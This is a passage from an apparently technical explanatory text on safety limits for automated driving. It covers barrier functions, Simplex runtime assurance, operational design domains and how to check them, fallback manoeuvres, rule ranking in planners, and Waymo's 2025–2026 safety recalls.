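Take a car approaching a fallen branch, with *D* the distance to the branch, *v* the speed and *a* the hardest braking the road allows. Ignoring the response time, a suitable function is the distance left over after a full stop:

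*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 m/s and 50 m from the branch, with braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 33 m to stop and *h* is about +17 m, so the state is safe. If the road allows only 1.5 m/s², roughly the deceleration of tyres sliding on hard-packed snow, the car needs 133 m and *h* is about −83 m. The car may still look under control, but if it can only brake, it will hit the branch at about 57 km/h.

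On the road with good grip, the condition on d*h*/d*t* gives a minimum braking rate of *a*(1 − *γh*/*v*). With *γ* at 1 per second, the filter requires at least 1 m/s² of braking at this point, and the full 6 m/s² if *h* reaches zero. With *γ* at 0.5, it already requires 3.5 m/s² at this point. If the car is still travelling at 20 m/s, the first setting starts to require braking 53 m from the branch and the second 73 m from it. Both settings are safe in theory, but the lower value makes the filter intervene earlier and leaves more room for error.

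### States from which the car can recover

Software could not have enforced the obvious limit, *D* > 0 (the car must not touch the branch), though it could have checked it easily. A car one metre from the branch and approaching it at 20 m/s is still within that limit, but nothing the software does can prevent a collision.

An enforceable limit must lie inside the recoverable set, the states from which at least one available sequence of commands keeps the vehicle safe from then on. A car 50 m from the branch can recover from speeds up to 24.5 m/s if it can brake at 6 m/s², but only up to 12.2 m/s if it can brake at 1.5 m/s². If a designer draws the limit outside the recoverable set, the monitor will report violations correctly but too late to act on them. The same reasoning applies to the inner of a drone's two boundaries.

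The recoverable set also depends on which manoeuvres the designer counts. On the slippery road, the car cannot brake in time, but it might be able to steer clear. With 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, it could move 3 m across in two seconds, while travelling 40 m forward. It would then drift about another 3 m before it stopped moving sideways, so it would need more space than one empty lane. Hasuo describes an extension of RSS that counts swerves as well as braking, which permits smaller gaps. But a limit that relies on an empty lane also depends on how reliably the car can detect that the lane is empty.

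### A simple controller in reserve

Planning software for city driving contains large neural networks, and nobody can prove much about what they will do. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, does not require such proofs. A complex controller normally drives, while a runtime monitor checks during operation whether the vehicle is still inside its limits. If the complex controller is about to take the vehicle outside them, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers can analyse fully. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

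Hasuo shows how RSS fits into the design. The switch checks whether the gap is safe, and if it isn't, the simple controller carries out the proper response. Once the gap is safe again, the complex controller resumes. The safety proof depends only on the switch and the simple controller, so it holds even if the complex controller behaves absurdly. But the proof covers only situations for which someone has written a rule. In all others, the complex controller drives without this protection, and Hasuo notes that the number of situations to cover is huge.

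The switch also has to act slightly early. Suppose it checks ten times a second, the car is doing 20 m/s towards the branch, and braking of 6 m/s² is available. The car needs 33.3 m to stop. But before the next check, the complex controller could accelerate the car at 2 m/s². The car would then travel 2 m, and its stopping distance would rise to 34 m. The switch therefore has to act if the branch is less than 36 m away, and a monitor that checks less often needs a larger margin.

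### The F-16's last-moment recovery

The best-known system of this kind in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter. It is designed for cases where the pilot blacks out in a hard turn or loses track of the ground while concentrating on a target. Here the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about 5 g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes control only when the path would no longer clear the ground by a set buffer, then flies the manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back to the pilot.

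The US Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS in 2014 and by the early 2020s credited it with saving about a dozen pilots. In May 2016, for example, a trainee over Arizona blacked out during a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive.

The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, and their second was that it not impede the pilot. Avoiding collisions with the ground, the system's purpose, came third because F-16 pilots fly low deliberately and would distrust or switch off a system that kept taking the controls. This ranking is why the system waits until almost the last moment to act, and why it is meant to stay inactive rather than act on bad data. The designers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes so that pilots would leave it on.

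The protection depends on an accurate map, a correct position and an aircraft that still responds to its controls. These are easier to ensure than their equivalents on a road, because the ground does not move and the sky above it is usually empty. A car has to avoid things that are not on any map and that react to it, and its simplest manoeuvre, stopping, can put it in the path of a lorry. The F-16's record is good evidence that switching late to a simple manoeuvre can work in service, but it provides little evidence of how often this would work in traffic.

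### When the car overestimates its grip

A wrong friction estimate undermines all three methods, since each relies on a braking rate. Suppose a car keeps the 41 m gap from the worked example, expecting to brake at 5 m/s². The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² on a strip that other tyres have cleared, but the following car is on packed snow and can brake at only 2 m/s². It needed a gap of 143 m, so it hits the stopped car at more than 70 km/h. If both cars had been on the snow, 41 m would have been more than enough. Koopman and colleagues give a similar example, and stress that the friction under each tyre during the stop matters, not the average for the road.

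The barrier function also fails without warning. With *a* set to 6 m/s² on the road that allows only 1.5 m/s², the filter calculates *h* as +17 m when it is actually −83 m. It commands gentle braking of 1 m/s² when even full braking would not be enough. A Simplex design has the same problem if its switch uses the same estimate, because even a trustworthy reserve controller has to stop the car with the same tyres on the same snow.

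A simulation by Yang, Li and colleagues, reported in *VLM-CASE* (July 2026), shows how much a correct estimate of road friction matters. A simulated car followed another that braked hard to a stop. One controller used RSS-type limits that always assumed dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8. It succeeded in all 18 runs on a dry road, 17 of 18 on a wet road and 9 of 18 on snow. On snow, the car usually failed because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane, since braking and steering share the same grip. It seldom failed because the gap to the car ahead was too small.

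A second controller adjusted its limits to the road surface and succeeded in all 54 runs. A vision-language model, a type of AI that interprets images and answers in text, labeled the road as dry, wet or snowy from a camera image, and a table converted the label into a friction coefficient of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. Koopman and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2019, dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with its own proven gap. In their example for cars at 25 m/s, the gaps range from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on the region the car selects.

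Yang and colleagues' model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, up from 84% before it was trained on images from a simulator. The test images came from the same simulator, so the results don't show how often the model would be right in a real car. The model also has no label for ice. If it labelled black ice as a wet road, the car would be driven as if it could brake at about 3.9 m/s², when the ice might allow only 1 m/s². The model updates its assessment only every two seconds, in which time a car at 25 m/s travels 50 m.

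### When the car misses an object

The formulas assume that *D*, the distance to the next object, is correct. If the car doesn't detect the branch, *D* is the distance to whatever lies beyond it, and the filter correctly calculates from that distance that there is plenty of room. All three guarantees can also hold while the car drives into floodwater that its software has not treated as an obstacle.

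RSS covers areas where the car can detect that its view is blocked, such as behind a van where a pedestrian might step out. The designer assumes that someone could be there and that they would emerge no faster than a set speed. Koopman and colleagues note that this assumption needs care, because traffic would stop if cars treated every parked vehicle as certain to be hiding a child. RSS does not help when the vision software fails to recognise an object in plain view.

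Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. If each one made a dangerous error once in about 30,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. Testing each subsystem separately would then take far less driving than testing the whole car. But independence is hard to achieve. Heavy spray can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and a dark branch on a dark road is harder for both to detect.

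A monitor could instead watch the vision software for signs of error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* for aircraft that use cameras to find the runway. They consider conventional monitors effective where a system can measure its own state and surroundings and engineers can define the hazards in advance. Neural networks for vision are much harder to monitor because there is often no other method of doing the same task to check them against. Many monitors look for images unlike those in the training data, but this is only a rough guide, since a network can handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one. A switch that relies on the same network as the planner will therefore tend to miss the same things.

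### When the car brakes for nothing

Designers can reduce the risk of both failures by assuming worse roads and harder braking by other cars, but the car will then intervene more often when nothing is wrong. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates near-miss scenarios for testing, notes that RSS can overestimate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision in such encounters. In the worked example, a gap of 12.5 m is enough if both cars can in fact brake at 8 m/s² and the rear one does not accelerate during its half-second delay, but RSS treats any gap under 41 m as dangerous.

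Drivers regularly merge into gaps shorter than that. Suppose a car moves in 30 m ahead and holds the same speed of 25 m/s. No collision is developing, but the gap is below 41 m, so RSS requires the automated car to brake at 5 m/s² for about 0.4 s after its response time, until it has lost about 2 m/s. The driver behind sees it brake for no obvious reason. UN Regulation 157 counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so this braking is right at the threshold. With the more cautious assumption of 4 m/s², the car brakes for about a second and loses twice as much speed.

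Barrier functions and Simplex designs make the car brake needlessly for the same reasons, and also when the sensors falsely detect an object. The planner cannot overrule a hard limit, so the car keeps braking until the sensor data changes, whereas a human driver who brakes for a shadow can look again and release the pedal.

Limits that adapt to the conditions can avoid some of this. Yang and colleagues also had their simulated car follow another at a steady speed. The adaptive controller kept an average gap of 24 m in clear daylight and 48 m on an unlit night. Another controller, which used the same kind of AI model to adjust its driving but had no formal limits, kept about 51 m in both conditions. Neither had a collision in these runs. On snow with no car ahead, the adaptive controller stayed in its lane by slowing before bends to an average of 44 km/h. The controller that assumed dry asphalt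 stayed in its lane in only 6 of 18 such runs.

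## Writing down the permitted conditions and noticing when they end

Control barrier functions and Simplex designs limit what a car does from one moment to the next, but they rely on assumptions about grip and detection range that hold only on certain roads and in certain weather. Designers therefore have to write down the permitted conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), precisely enough for software to check them, and the car has to detect when it is about to leave the ODD.

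### What an ODD has to list

Standards bodies publish lists of attributes so that designers don't overlook any. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification better known as PAS 1883, sorts them into three groups:

- **Scenery** is everything that stays in place, such as road types, lane widths, junctions, bridges and roadworks.
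- **Environmental conditions** are weather, light, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, and radio connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are other traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, uses the same groups. BSI withdrew its own list in March 2025, and the new PAS 1883 is a guide to applying the international one. NHTSA has used six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits and traffic density), objects, environmental conditions, connectivity, and zones. The British and American lists cover much the same conditions but group some of them differently. Roadworks, for example, count as scenery in the British list and as a zone in the American one.

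It matters much more whether the car can check each entry. The 2022 draft of *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503) requires an objective measurement for every attribute. An example ODD that BSI prints, from an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, permits wind of up to 15 m/s and rain of up to 10 mm/h, which instruments can measure, but it gives no figure for standing water, which it permits in "small depths only". A second version of the same ODD, written out in sentences, allows standing water without mentioning depth.

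Broad entries can also commit a company to more than it intends. Under BSI's rules, a company that lists an attribute without details must comply with every condition that attribute covers. If it writes only "rain: yes", its car must handle even heavy rain. If it designed the car for light rain, it must say so and give the rainfall rate.

### From "no heavy rain" to a number

BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h, heavy up to 50 mm/h, violent up to 100 mm/h, and a cloudburst above that. On this scale, "no heavy rain" means less than 7.6 mm/h. But rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so BSI also requires stating the period and area over which the figure is averaged. A weather radar that averages over a square kilometre may show 5 mm/h while a downpour is hitting the car.

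The averaging period determines how quickly the car reacts. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (45 mph) in steady rain of 2 mm/h, and the rain suddenly increases to 20 mm/h. A ten-minute average takes just over three minutes to reach the limit of 7.6 mm/h, and the car travels another 3.7 km in that time. A one-minute average takes 19 seconds, or less than 400 m. But a 30-second burst of 20 mm/h on a dry day also pushes the one-minute average over the limit, so the car abandons its trip because of a brief shower. The draft of *Road Vehicles* lets manufacturers build a tolerance into the boundary, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

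A rain gauge that counts in steps of 0.2 mm is too slow to support a one-minute average at 7.6 mm/h. Only 0.13 mm of rain falls in a minute at that rate, so the gauge would need more than a minute and a half to register one step. The car needs a faster sensor, such as an optical one on the windscreen, and its makers have to calibrate that sensor against a proper gauge.

A usable version of "no heavy rain" might read: *the car is outside its ODD when rainfall at the windscreen sensor, averaged over the last 60 seconds, reaches 7.6 mm/h, and is inside again once that average has stayed below 5 mm/h for ten minutes.* The gap between the two figures stops the car from switching back and forth when the rain stays close to the limit.

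Rainfall is still only an indirect measure of grip and detection range, which are what the designer cares about. BSI notes that the effect on sensors may depend on drop size, and a road stays wet after the rain stops. Visibility in fog is defined by what people can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that work at the same wavelengths as the human eye. It therefore makes sense to set a limit for detection range itself as well as for the weather.

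A short ODD for an imaginary freeway robotaxi could look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Listed stretches of divided freeway, with their ramps | Map and satellite position |
| Roadworks | None | Published schedules, cameras |
| Speed on a dry road | Up to 65 mph (29 m/s) | Wheel sensors |
| Speed in rain or on a wet road | Up to 45 mph (20 m/s) | Wheel sensors, rain sensor, cameras |
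| Rain | One-minute average below 7.6 mm/h | Rain sensor |
| Air temperature | Above 4 °C, to avoid ice | Thermometer |
| Detection range | At least 120 m when dry, 80 m when wet | Distance at which the car detects signs that are on its map |
| Water on the road | None of unknown depth | Cameras, laser scanner |

### Limits that depend on each other

The table gives two speed limits because a single limit of 65 mph, listed separately from a rain limit of 7.6 mm/h, would appear to allow 65 mph in rain. With the braking rates used earlier, the car can stop within its detection range from 65 mph on a dry road, but only from 45 mph or less in rain.

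Together, though, the two limits allow the car to drive at 65 mph in the rain, when it needs 155 m to stop but can detect a fallen branch only 80 m ahead. It would hit the branch at about 47 mph without having broken either limit.

If *v* is the speed in m/s and *r* the rainfall in mm/h, the separate limits permit the set

{(*v*, *r*) : *v* ≤ 29 and *r* < 7.6}

which is a rectangle on a graph. The safe set is the same rectangle with a piece missing:

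{(*v*, *r*) : *r* < 7.6, with *v* ≤ 29 if the road is dry and *v* ≤ 20 if it is wet}

A designer who sets separate limits for speed and rain can make every permitted combination safe only by tightening one of the limits. The designer can hold the car to 45 mph in all weather, which lengthens a 30 km trip from 17 minutes to 25, or keep it off the road whenever it rains.

BSI gives a similar example, with limits of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain, and warns that a checklist may not capture such dependencies. (The draft of *Road Vehicles* uses the same numbers in km/h, which lowers both limits by more than a third.) BSI proposes writing the ODD in structured sentences, with a place for exceptions. That works for a few known combinations, but ten attributes form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, too many for anyone to think through.

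### A description that software can check

An ODD written in sentences is also hard for test software to use. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) instead write the ODD in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuring software. A template based on ISO 34503 gives each attribute a type and a permitted range. In their example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever fills in the template must choose left or right. Pkl rejects values outside the range and exports the result in standard formats that other programs can read.

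This catches a speed limit of 300 typed in place of 30, and it gives the designers, testers and assessors one version to work from. It can't catch a wrong limit that is well formed. The example also stores the speed limit as a number without a unit, so the software would not detect a switch from mph to km/h.

Designers also have to decide how to treat conditions that nobody listed. A *restrictive* ODD permits only the conditions it lists, while a *permissive* one permits everything except what it lists. If no one thought of flooded roads, only the permissive version lets the car drive on them. Skoglund and colleagues use the restrictive form, which seems right for a robotaxi because forgotten conditions are likely to be rare ones that the company has seldom tested.

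Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give a more general definition. They start with a space *X*, in which each point is one combination of values, such as a speed, a rainfall and a temperature. Each rule *Rᵢ* picks out the points that satisfy it, and the permitted conditions are the points that satisfy every rule:

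*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Rᵣ*

A single rule can combine several quantities, such as speed and rain, but finding the rules is difficult.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose to derive the permitted set from records of past operation. Their method has four main steps:

1. The software removes duplicates from the records of acceptable operation and centres a bell-shaped curve on each remaining one. The curve has a value of 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Where records are close together the curves are wide, and around an isolated record the curve is narrow, so a lone record extends the ODD only slightly.
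2. It combines the curves into a single score for any point *x*:

   *α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

If two nearby records each contribute 0.5, for example, the score is 0.75. The software then checks the score at points that people have marked as outside the ODD. If a point scores too high, the software narrows the curve that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until all the points score below a set ceiling. Finally, it sets the membership threshold using acceptable records that it held back at the start, so that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, falls outside.

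The researchers tested the method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal, using 622,110 and 385,925 records respectively. They already knew the true ODD, so they could check the method's answers on a million test points for each version. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the ODD, compared with 79% and 74% of all test points. But at the 10% threshold the method accepted only 59% of the permitted points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD.

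A simpler approach is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record. The hull works poorly when conditions interact. If a robotaxi has records at 65 mph in dry weather and at 45 mph in rain of 7 mm/h, the hull also contains the point halfway between them, 55 mph in rain of 3.5 mm/h, which the sample ODD prohibits. When Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the vertical system's ODD, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. Their own method accepted 4%, and about 0.6% after they gave it example points from the region to exclude.

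The approach finds where a system has operated, which may not be where it is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay in the ODD if they are in the records. A fleet that had often driven through shallow floodwater without harm would have floodwater in its ODD. The method also works poorly when data are sparse. In a test with five quantities and a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true region was no more than 3% at the standard curve width and up to 59% with narrower curves. The threshold in step 4 limits how many acceptable records the method excludes, but the method is still sensitive to the curve width. The sample ODD has more than five quantities, and a real one has many more.

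Data-derived conditions therefore seem most useful for checking an ODD that experts have written. If the experts permit a combination of conditions that the fleet has never driven in, someone should ask what evidence supports permitting it.

### What a map can confirm and what the car must perceive

The car has to compare the ODD with present conditions throughout the trip. For some attributes, a map, a clock and the car's position are enough. The car can look up the type of road, the number of lanes and the boundary of its service area, and calculate whether the sun will be low and straight ahead. The operator can check all of this before departure and correct an error for the whole fleet at once. Satellite positioning can fail, but the receiver normally reports a lost signal or a large uncertainty, so the car can respond.

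The car itself has to perceive rain at its location, spray, faded lane markings, debris and standing water. When perception fails, the ODD check usually fails too, without warning. If the cameras miss the water in a dip, the monitor reports that the car is inside its ODD.

Some conditions can fall into either group. Planned roadworks are on the map if the road authority publishes them and the operator loads the update. If either step fails, the car depends on detecting the cones, as it does when a freeway lane closes without notice.

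The runway study by Dario and colleagues shows how the gap arises. Their written ODD required the aircraft to approach within a certain cone of positions and angles, the runway to be marked and fully visible, and the weather to be clear in daylight. The monitor checked only the position and angles, because the image collection had no weather data. The researchers then degraded 2,212 test images with fog, blur, noise and other faults, at three levels of severity. These changes did not affect the position data, so the monitor could not detect them, even though fog was outside the written ODD.

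They remedy this by adding monitors that don't rely on the ODD's list. One compares each image's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail with the range in the training images, and rejects outliers, so it can flag a foggy image without a rule about fog. Another checks for patterns inside the network that differ from those that accompany correct detections.

Designers can also make the failure easier to notice by requiring positive evidence that each condition is met. A car that can't confirm a condition should treat it as unmet. The sample ODD requires such evidence for detection range. If the map shows a sign 120 m ahead and the car does not detect it until it is 60 m away, the car's detection range has dropped, whatever the cause. Standing water is harder to check this way because there is no known puddle to test against.

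The same distinction affects what a company can honestly promise when it certifies to California that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the ODD. A company can test its software to show that the cars will not drive themselves outside a geofence, but if the ODD excludes water of unknown depth, it can show only how often the cars detected such water in tests.

### Leaving the ODD, step by step

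Suppose the sample robotaxi is on the freeway at 20 m/s, the rain is getting heavier, and the next exit is 4 km away.

1. **Sensing.** The one-minute average is 3 mm/h and rising by 1 mm/h every minute. The car is still well inside its limit.
2. **Decision.** The car needs 200 seconds to reach the exit, in which time the rain will increase by about 3.3 mm/h. It must therefore commit to leaving by the time the average reaches 4.3 mm/h. The draft of *Road Vehicles* calls for this kind of forecast, with enough time in hand to act on it. The trigger lies inside the limit, as with the drone's two boundaries.
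3. **Fallback.** The car takes the exit. If the rain worsens faster than forecast, it slows down and makes for the shoulder instead.
4. **Minimal risk condition.** The car stops somewhere out of the traffic and switches on its hazard lights.
5. **Remote help.** A person at an operations centre looks through the car's cameras and decides whether it should wait, continue when the rain eases, or stay put until staff collect it.

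The sequence can fail at the first step if a car leaves its ODD without detecting it. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. The car may keep driving normally for some time, but if a component then fails, no one has established that the car can still stop safely, so the outcome depends partly on luck.

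Conditions can also change too quickly to forecast. When a cloudburst begins, the car may be outside its ODD before it has started to respond. Brettin and colleagues note that SAE's J3016 tolerates brief operation outside the ODD after such a sudden change. The fallback therefore has to work in somewhat worse conditions than the ODD allows for ordinary driving, and testing it only within the ODD misses the conditions in which the car is most likely to need it.

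### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A stopped car may be a serious hazard on a freeway. Suppose the robotaxi stops in its lane because the rain has passed the limit. A human driver approaches at 29 m/s on the same slippery road, realises from 150 m away that the robotaxi has stopped, and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking.

Braking at 3 m/s², the driver needs 184 m to stop and hits the robotaxi at about 51 km/h. The danger lasts as long as the robotaxi stays there. In a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 250 drivers have to brake or swerve in ten minutes.

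Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre which ignores its surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends in a stable stop. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and judged this way of stopping unsafe under their assumptions. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a human would. They expect freeways to be worse, which is plausible given the higher speeds, but they did not simulate them.

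Stopping as soon as the car leaves its ODD is therefore a poor rule for a freeway. If the rain is slightly over the limit and the exit is 500 m away, driving for another 25 seconds at 20 m/s is probably safer than stopping in the lane. The fallback has to compare the risks of its options, which requires working perception, so a car that has left its ODD because its sensors are failing may have only bad options.

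### What this means for remote driving

Many companies and researchers present remote help as a way to extend the ODD. When the car reaches roadworks that its ODD excludes, a person could steer it through by radio (remote driving) or suggest a path for the ADS to follow (remote assistance).

Brettin and colleagues ask what happens if the connection drops halfway through. The person can no longer control the car, so the ADS would have to bring it to a safe stop. But the person was driving because the ADS was not designed to work among roadworks. Better coverage makes this situation rarer but can't rule it out, since the vehicle's maker does not control the phone masts or how many people are using them.

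They conclude that a vehicle should operate only where it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without a connection. The ODD for automated driving and the ODD for remote driving must therefore both include only situations where it can do so. This applies the reasoning behind the recoverable set to whole journeys.

In one example, an automated driving system can drive on a motorway only in dry weather. A remote driver can also handle rain, and the car can stop safely by itself in either condition. Neither the system nor the remote driver can handle snow. An authority might then allow the service in summer, with remote drivers taking over when it rains, but refuse it in winter even if the phone signal is strong.

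The proposal still allows remote driving, because stopping safely among roadworks is easier than finding a way through them. *F* can therefore be larger than the ODD of the ADS, and remote driving can cover the difference. But Brettin and colleagues favour a separate on-board system whose only task is to reach a safe stop. They concede that this amounts to a Level 4 system, so companies would still face much of the difficulty they hoped to avoid by using remote drivers. They also accept that driving outside *F* might be justified in an emergency, such as a rescue during a natural disaster.

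The paper offers an argument and a worked example, but nobody has yet tested such a system. The argument is strong because its only premise is that connections sometimes fail. One of the researchers works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars, so the paper comes partly from within the industry. Germany's 2025 regulation on remotely driven vehicles already requires a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but doesn't specify in detail how the function must work.

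The same test, applied to a freeway robotaxi with no remote driver, shows that the sample ODD lacks a requirement for places to stop. Suppose the car can keep driving for 60 seconds at 20 m/s after a major sensor fault, or 1.2 km, and its route crosses a 2 km bridge with no shoulder. If the fault occurs in the first 800 m of the bridge, the car can't reach the far end and has to stop in a live lane. The operator can remove the bridge from the map or fit backup sensors that keep the car going for at least 100 seconds.

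## When limits conflict or go unrecognised: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Limits can conflict on real roads, though the sample robotaxi's never did. Keeping clear of a swerving lorry may mean entering a closed lane, and making way for one vehicle may mean driving past another that has its stop signal out. Software can also fail to recognise a limit. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars five times for crossing limits, and its reports describe both problems.

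### How one cost outweighs another

Planning software that scores its options adds up a cost for each path:

*J* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

Each *c* measures something undesirable, such as collision risk, hard braking or lost time, and each *w* is the weight the designer gives it. The car takes the path with the lowest total, and a closed lane only adds another term to that total.

Suppose a robotaxi on a freeway at night comes up behind a lorry that has slowed sharply. The next lane is empty, but a row of cones closes it off. The car can brake behind the lorry or steer between two cones. The software estimates a 1% risk of collision if the car brakes and 0.1% if it changes lane. The designer has given a collision a weight of 10,000 penalty points, so the risk adds 100 points to braking and 10 to changing lane. Hard braking adds another 10 for discomfort, for a total of 110.

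Entering a closed lane carries a penalty, which the software multiplies by its estimate of the probability that the lane is closed.

| Penalty | Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Total cost of entering | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 210 | Brakes |
| 60 | 100% | 70 | Enters |
| 200 | 40% | 90 | Enters |
| 60 | 40% | 34 | Enters |

With a penalty of 60, the car enters a lane that it has correctly recognised as closed. With a penalty of 200 and an estimate of 40%, the designer's priorities are adequate, but the software is too unsure of the cones for the penalty to keep the car out. Someone watching from the roadside would see the same manoeuvre in both cases.

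The collision estimate of 0.1% is also too low, because it covers only what the sensors can detect in an apparently empty lane. The penalty accounts for hazards they can't detect, such as a trench or a worker stepping out from behind a truck.

The designer could raise the penalty to 2,000, so that the car stays out whenever the estimate is above 5%. But a stray cone beside an open lane might then make the car brake hard behind the lorry, at ten times the risk of collision. Small penalties can also add up. If the penalty is 2 points for each second of waiting and 100 points for moving off too early, a stationary car will move off after 50 seconds.

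### When every path breaks a rule

A hard constraint rules out any path that breaks it, however well the path scores. Such a constraint would keep the robotaxi out of the coned-off lane, provided the software recognises the closure. The designer still has to decide whether to treat a lane as closed when the software estimates a 40% chance of closure.

Hard constraints can also leave the car with no permitted option. Suppose it detects that a lane is closed only after it has passed between the cones. If its rules prohibit driving in a closed lane, stopping in one and crossing a line of cones, every possible path breaks a rule. The problem is milder for a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid centre line, because it can wait. Sometimes the rule is wrong for the situation, as when a police officer waves traffic through a coned-off lane.

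Designers usually give the planner a way out. Instead of removing the path, the software minimises

*J* + *M·s*

where *s* measures how badly the path breaks the constraint and *M* is a very large number. If some path breaks nothing, the car takes it. Otherwise it takes a path that breaks the constraint as little as possible. But *M* is itself a weight, so the limit stays hard only as long as *M* outweighs everything the other costs can add up to. A designer who later adds a new cost without checking this can soften the limit by accident.

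### Ranking the rules

In 2019, Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car developer, proposed "rulebooks", which rank the rules instead of weighting them. A path scores zero on a rule it keeps, and higher the worse it breaks the rule. In the simplest version, the software compares two paths by finding the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ. It picks the path with the lower score on that rule, no matter how many lower-ranked rules that path breaks or how badly.

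People outside the company can also review a ranking. A school district could check that "stay stopped for a school bus" ranks above "do not hold up other vehicles", but it could do little with numerical weights of 60 and 200 instead.

A strict ranking handles the lorry example badly, though. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying out of closed lanes, the car enters the closed lane, because the collision risk is 0.1% there and 1% if it brakes. It would also enter if braking carried a risk of only 0.11%. If the ranking is reversed, the car brakes, but it would also run into a stopped lorry to avoid clipping a cone.

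Ignoring small differences in risk, an obvious remedy, can make the choice circular. Suppose the software ignores differences of less than one percentage point and then prefers the shorter delay. Path A has a collision risk of 0.2% and a delay of 20 seconds, path B has 0.9% and 10 seconds, and path C has 1.6% and no delay. B beats A and C beats B, because in each pair the risks are close enough to ignore. But A beats C, since their risks differ by 1.4 points, so the software has no best path. It can avoid the circle by treating every risk below 1% as zero, but then a path at 1.01% always loses to one at 0.99%, whatever the delay, and sensor noise could move a path across the threshold.

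The right ranking may also depend on the situation. A car should normally make way for an ambulance, but not by driving past a bus that is letting children off. Designers can write narrower rules for such cases, but this makes the list longer and harder to check. Ranking the rules also doesn't help if the software fails to recognise that one applies.

### Waymo's filings

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, with the number of vehicles and the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they go. The reports are valuable because Waymo has records from the cars that outsiders don't have. But they are Waymo's own account, and in the three reports on school buses, floods and freeway work zones, the company left the field for the cause blank and gave its explanations in the defect descriptions and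 chronologies.

The incidents involve three kinds of failure. In a failure to **perceive**, the software does not recognise something that should have stopped the car. In a failure to **rank**, it recognises the thing but gives priority to something else. In a failure to **restrict**, the company lets the car operate where it cannot be relied on to recognise such things and give them priority.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the details of the school bus recall, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives those of the work-zone recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the fleet size for the two recalls of November 2026.

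| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off before the bus had stopped signalling | New software, 5–17 November 2025 | Rank |
| Floods (26E026) | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater, then drove in | Interim: weather controls and map changes, 20 April 2026 | Rank and restrict |
| Freeway work zones (26E035) | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway sections and lanes | New software, 16–29 June 2026, and operational changes | Perceive, rank and restrict |
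| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | In development; no freeway trips meanwhile | Perceive and restrict, perhaps rank |
| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer | New software, complete by 6 November 2026 | Probably perceive |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gives 3,871 vehicles for November. That is the June figure, so the reporter probably carried it over.

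Waymo had already recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Most of the later recalls came after cars crossed a limit without hitting anything, so they reveal more about limits than a crash record could.

### School buses: a priority that did no harm until an update

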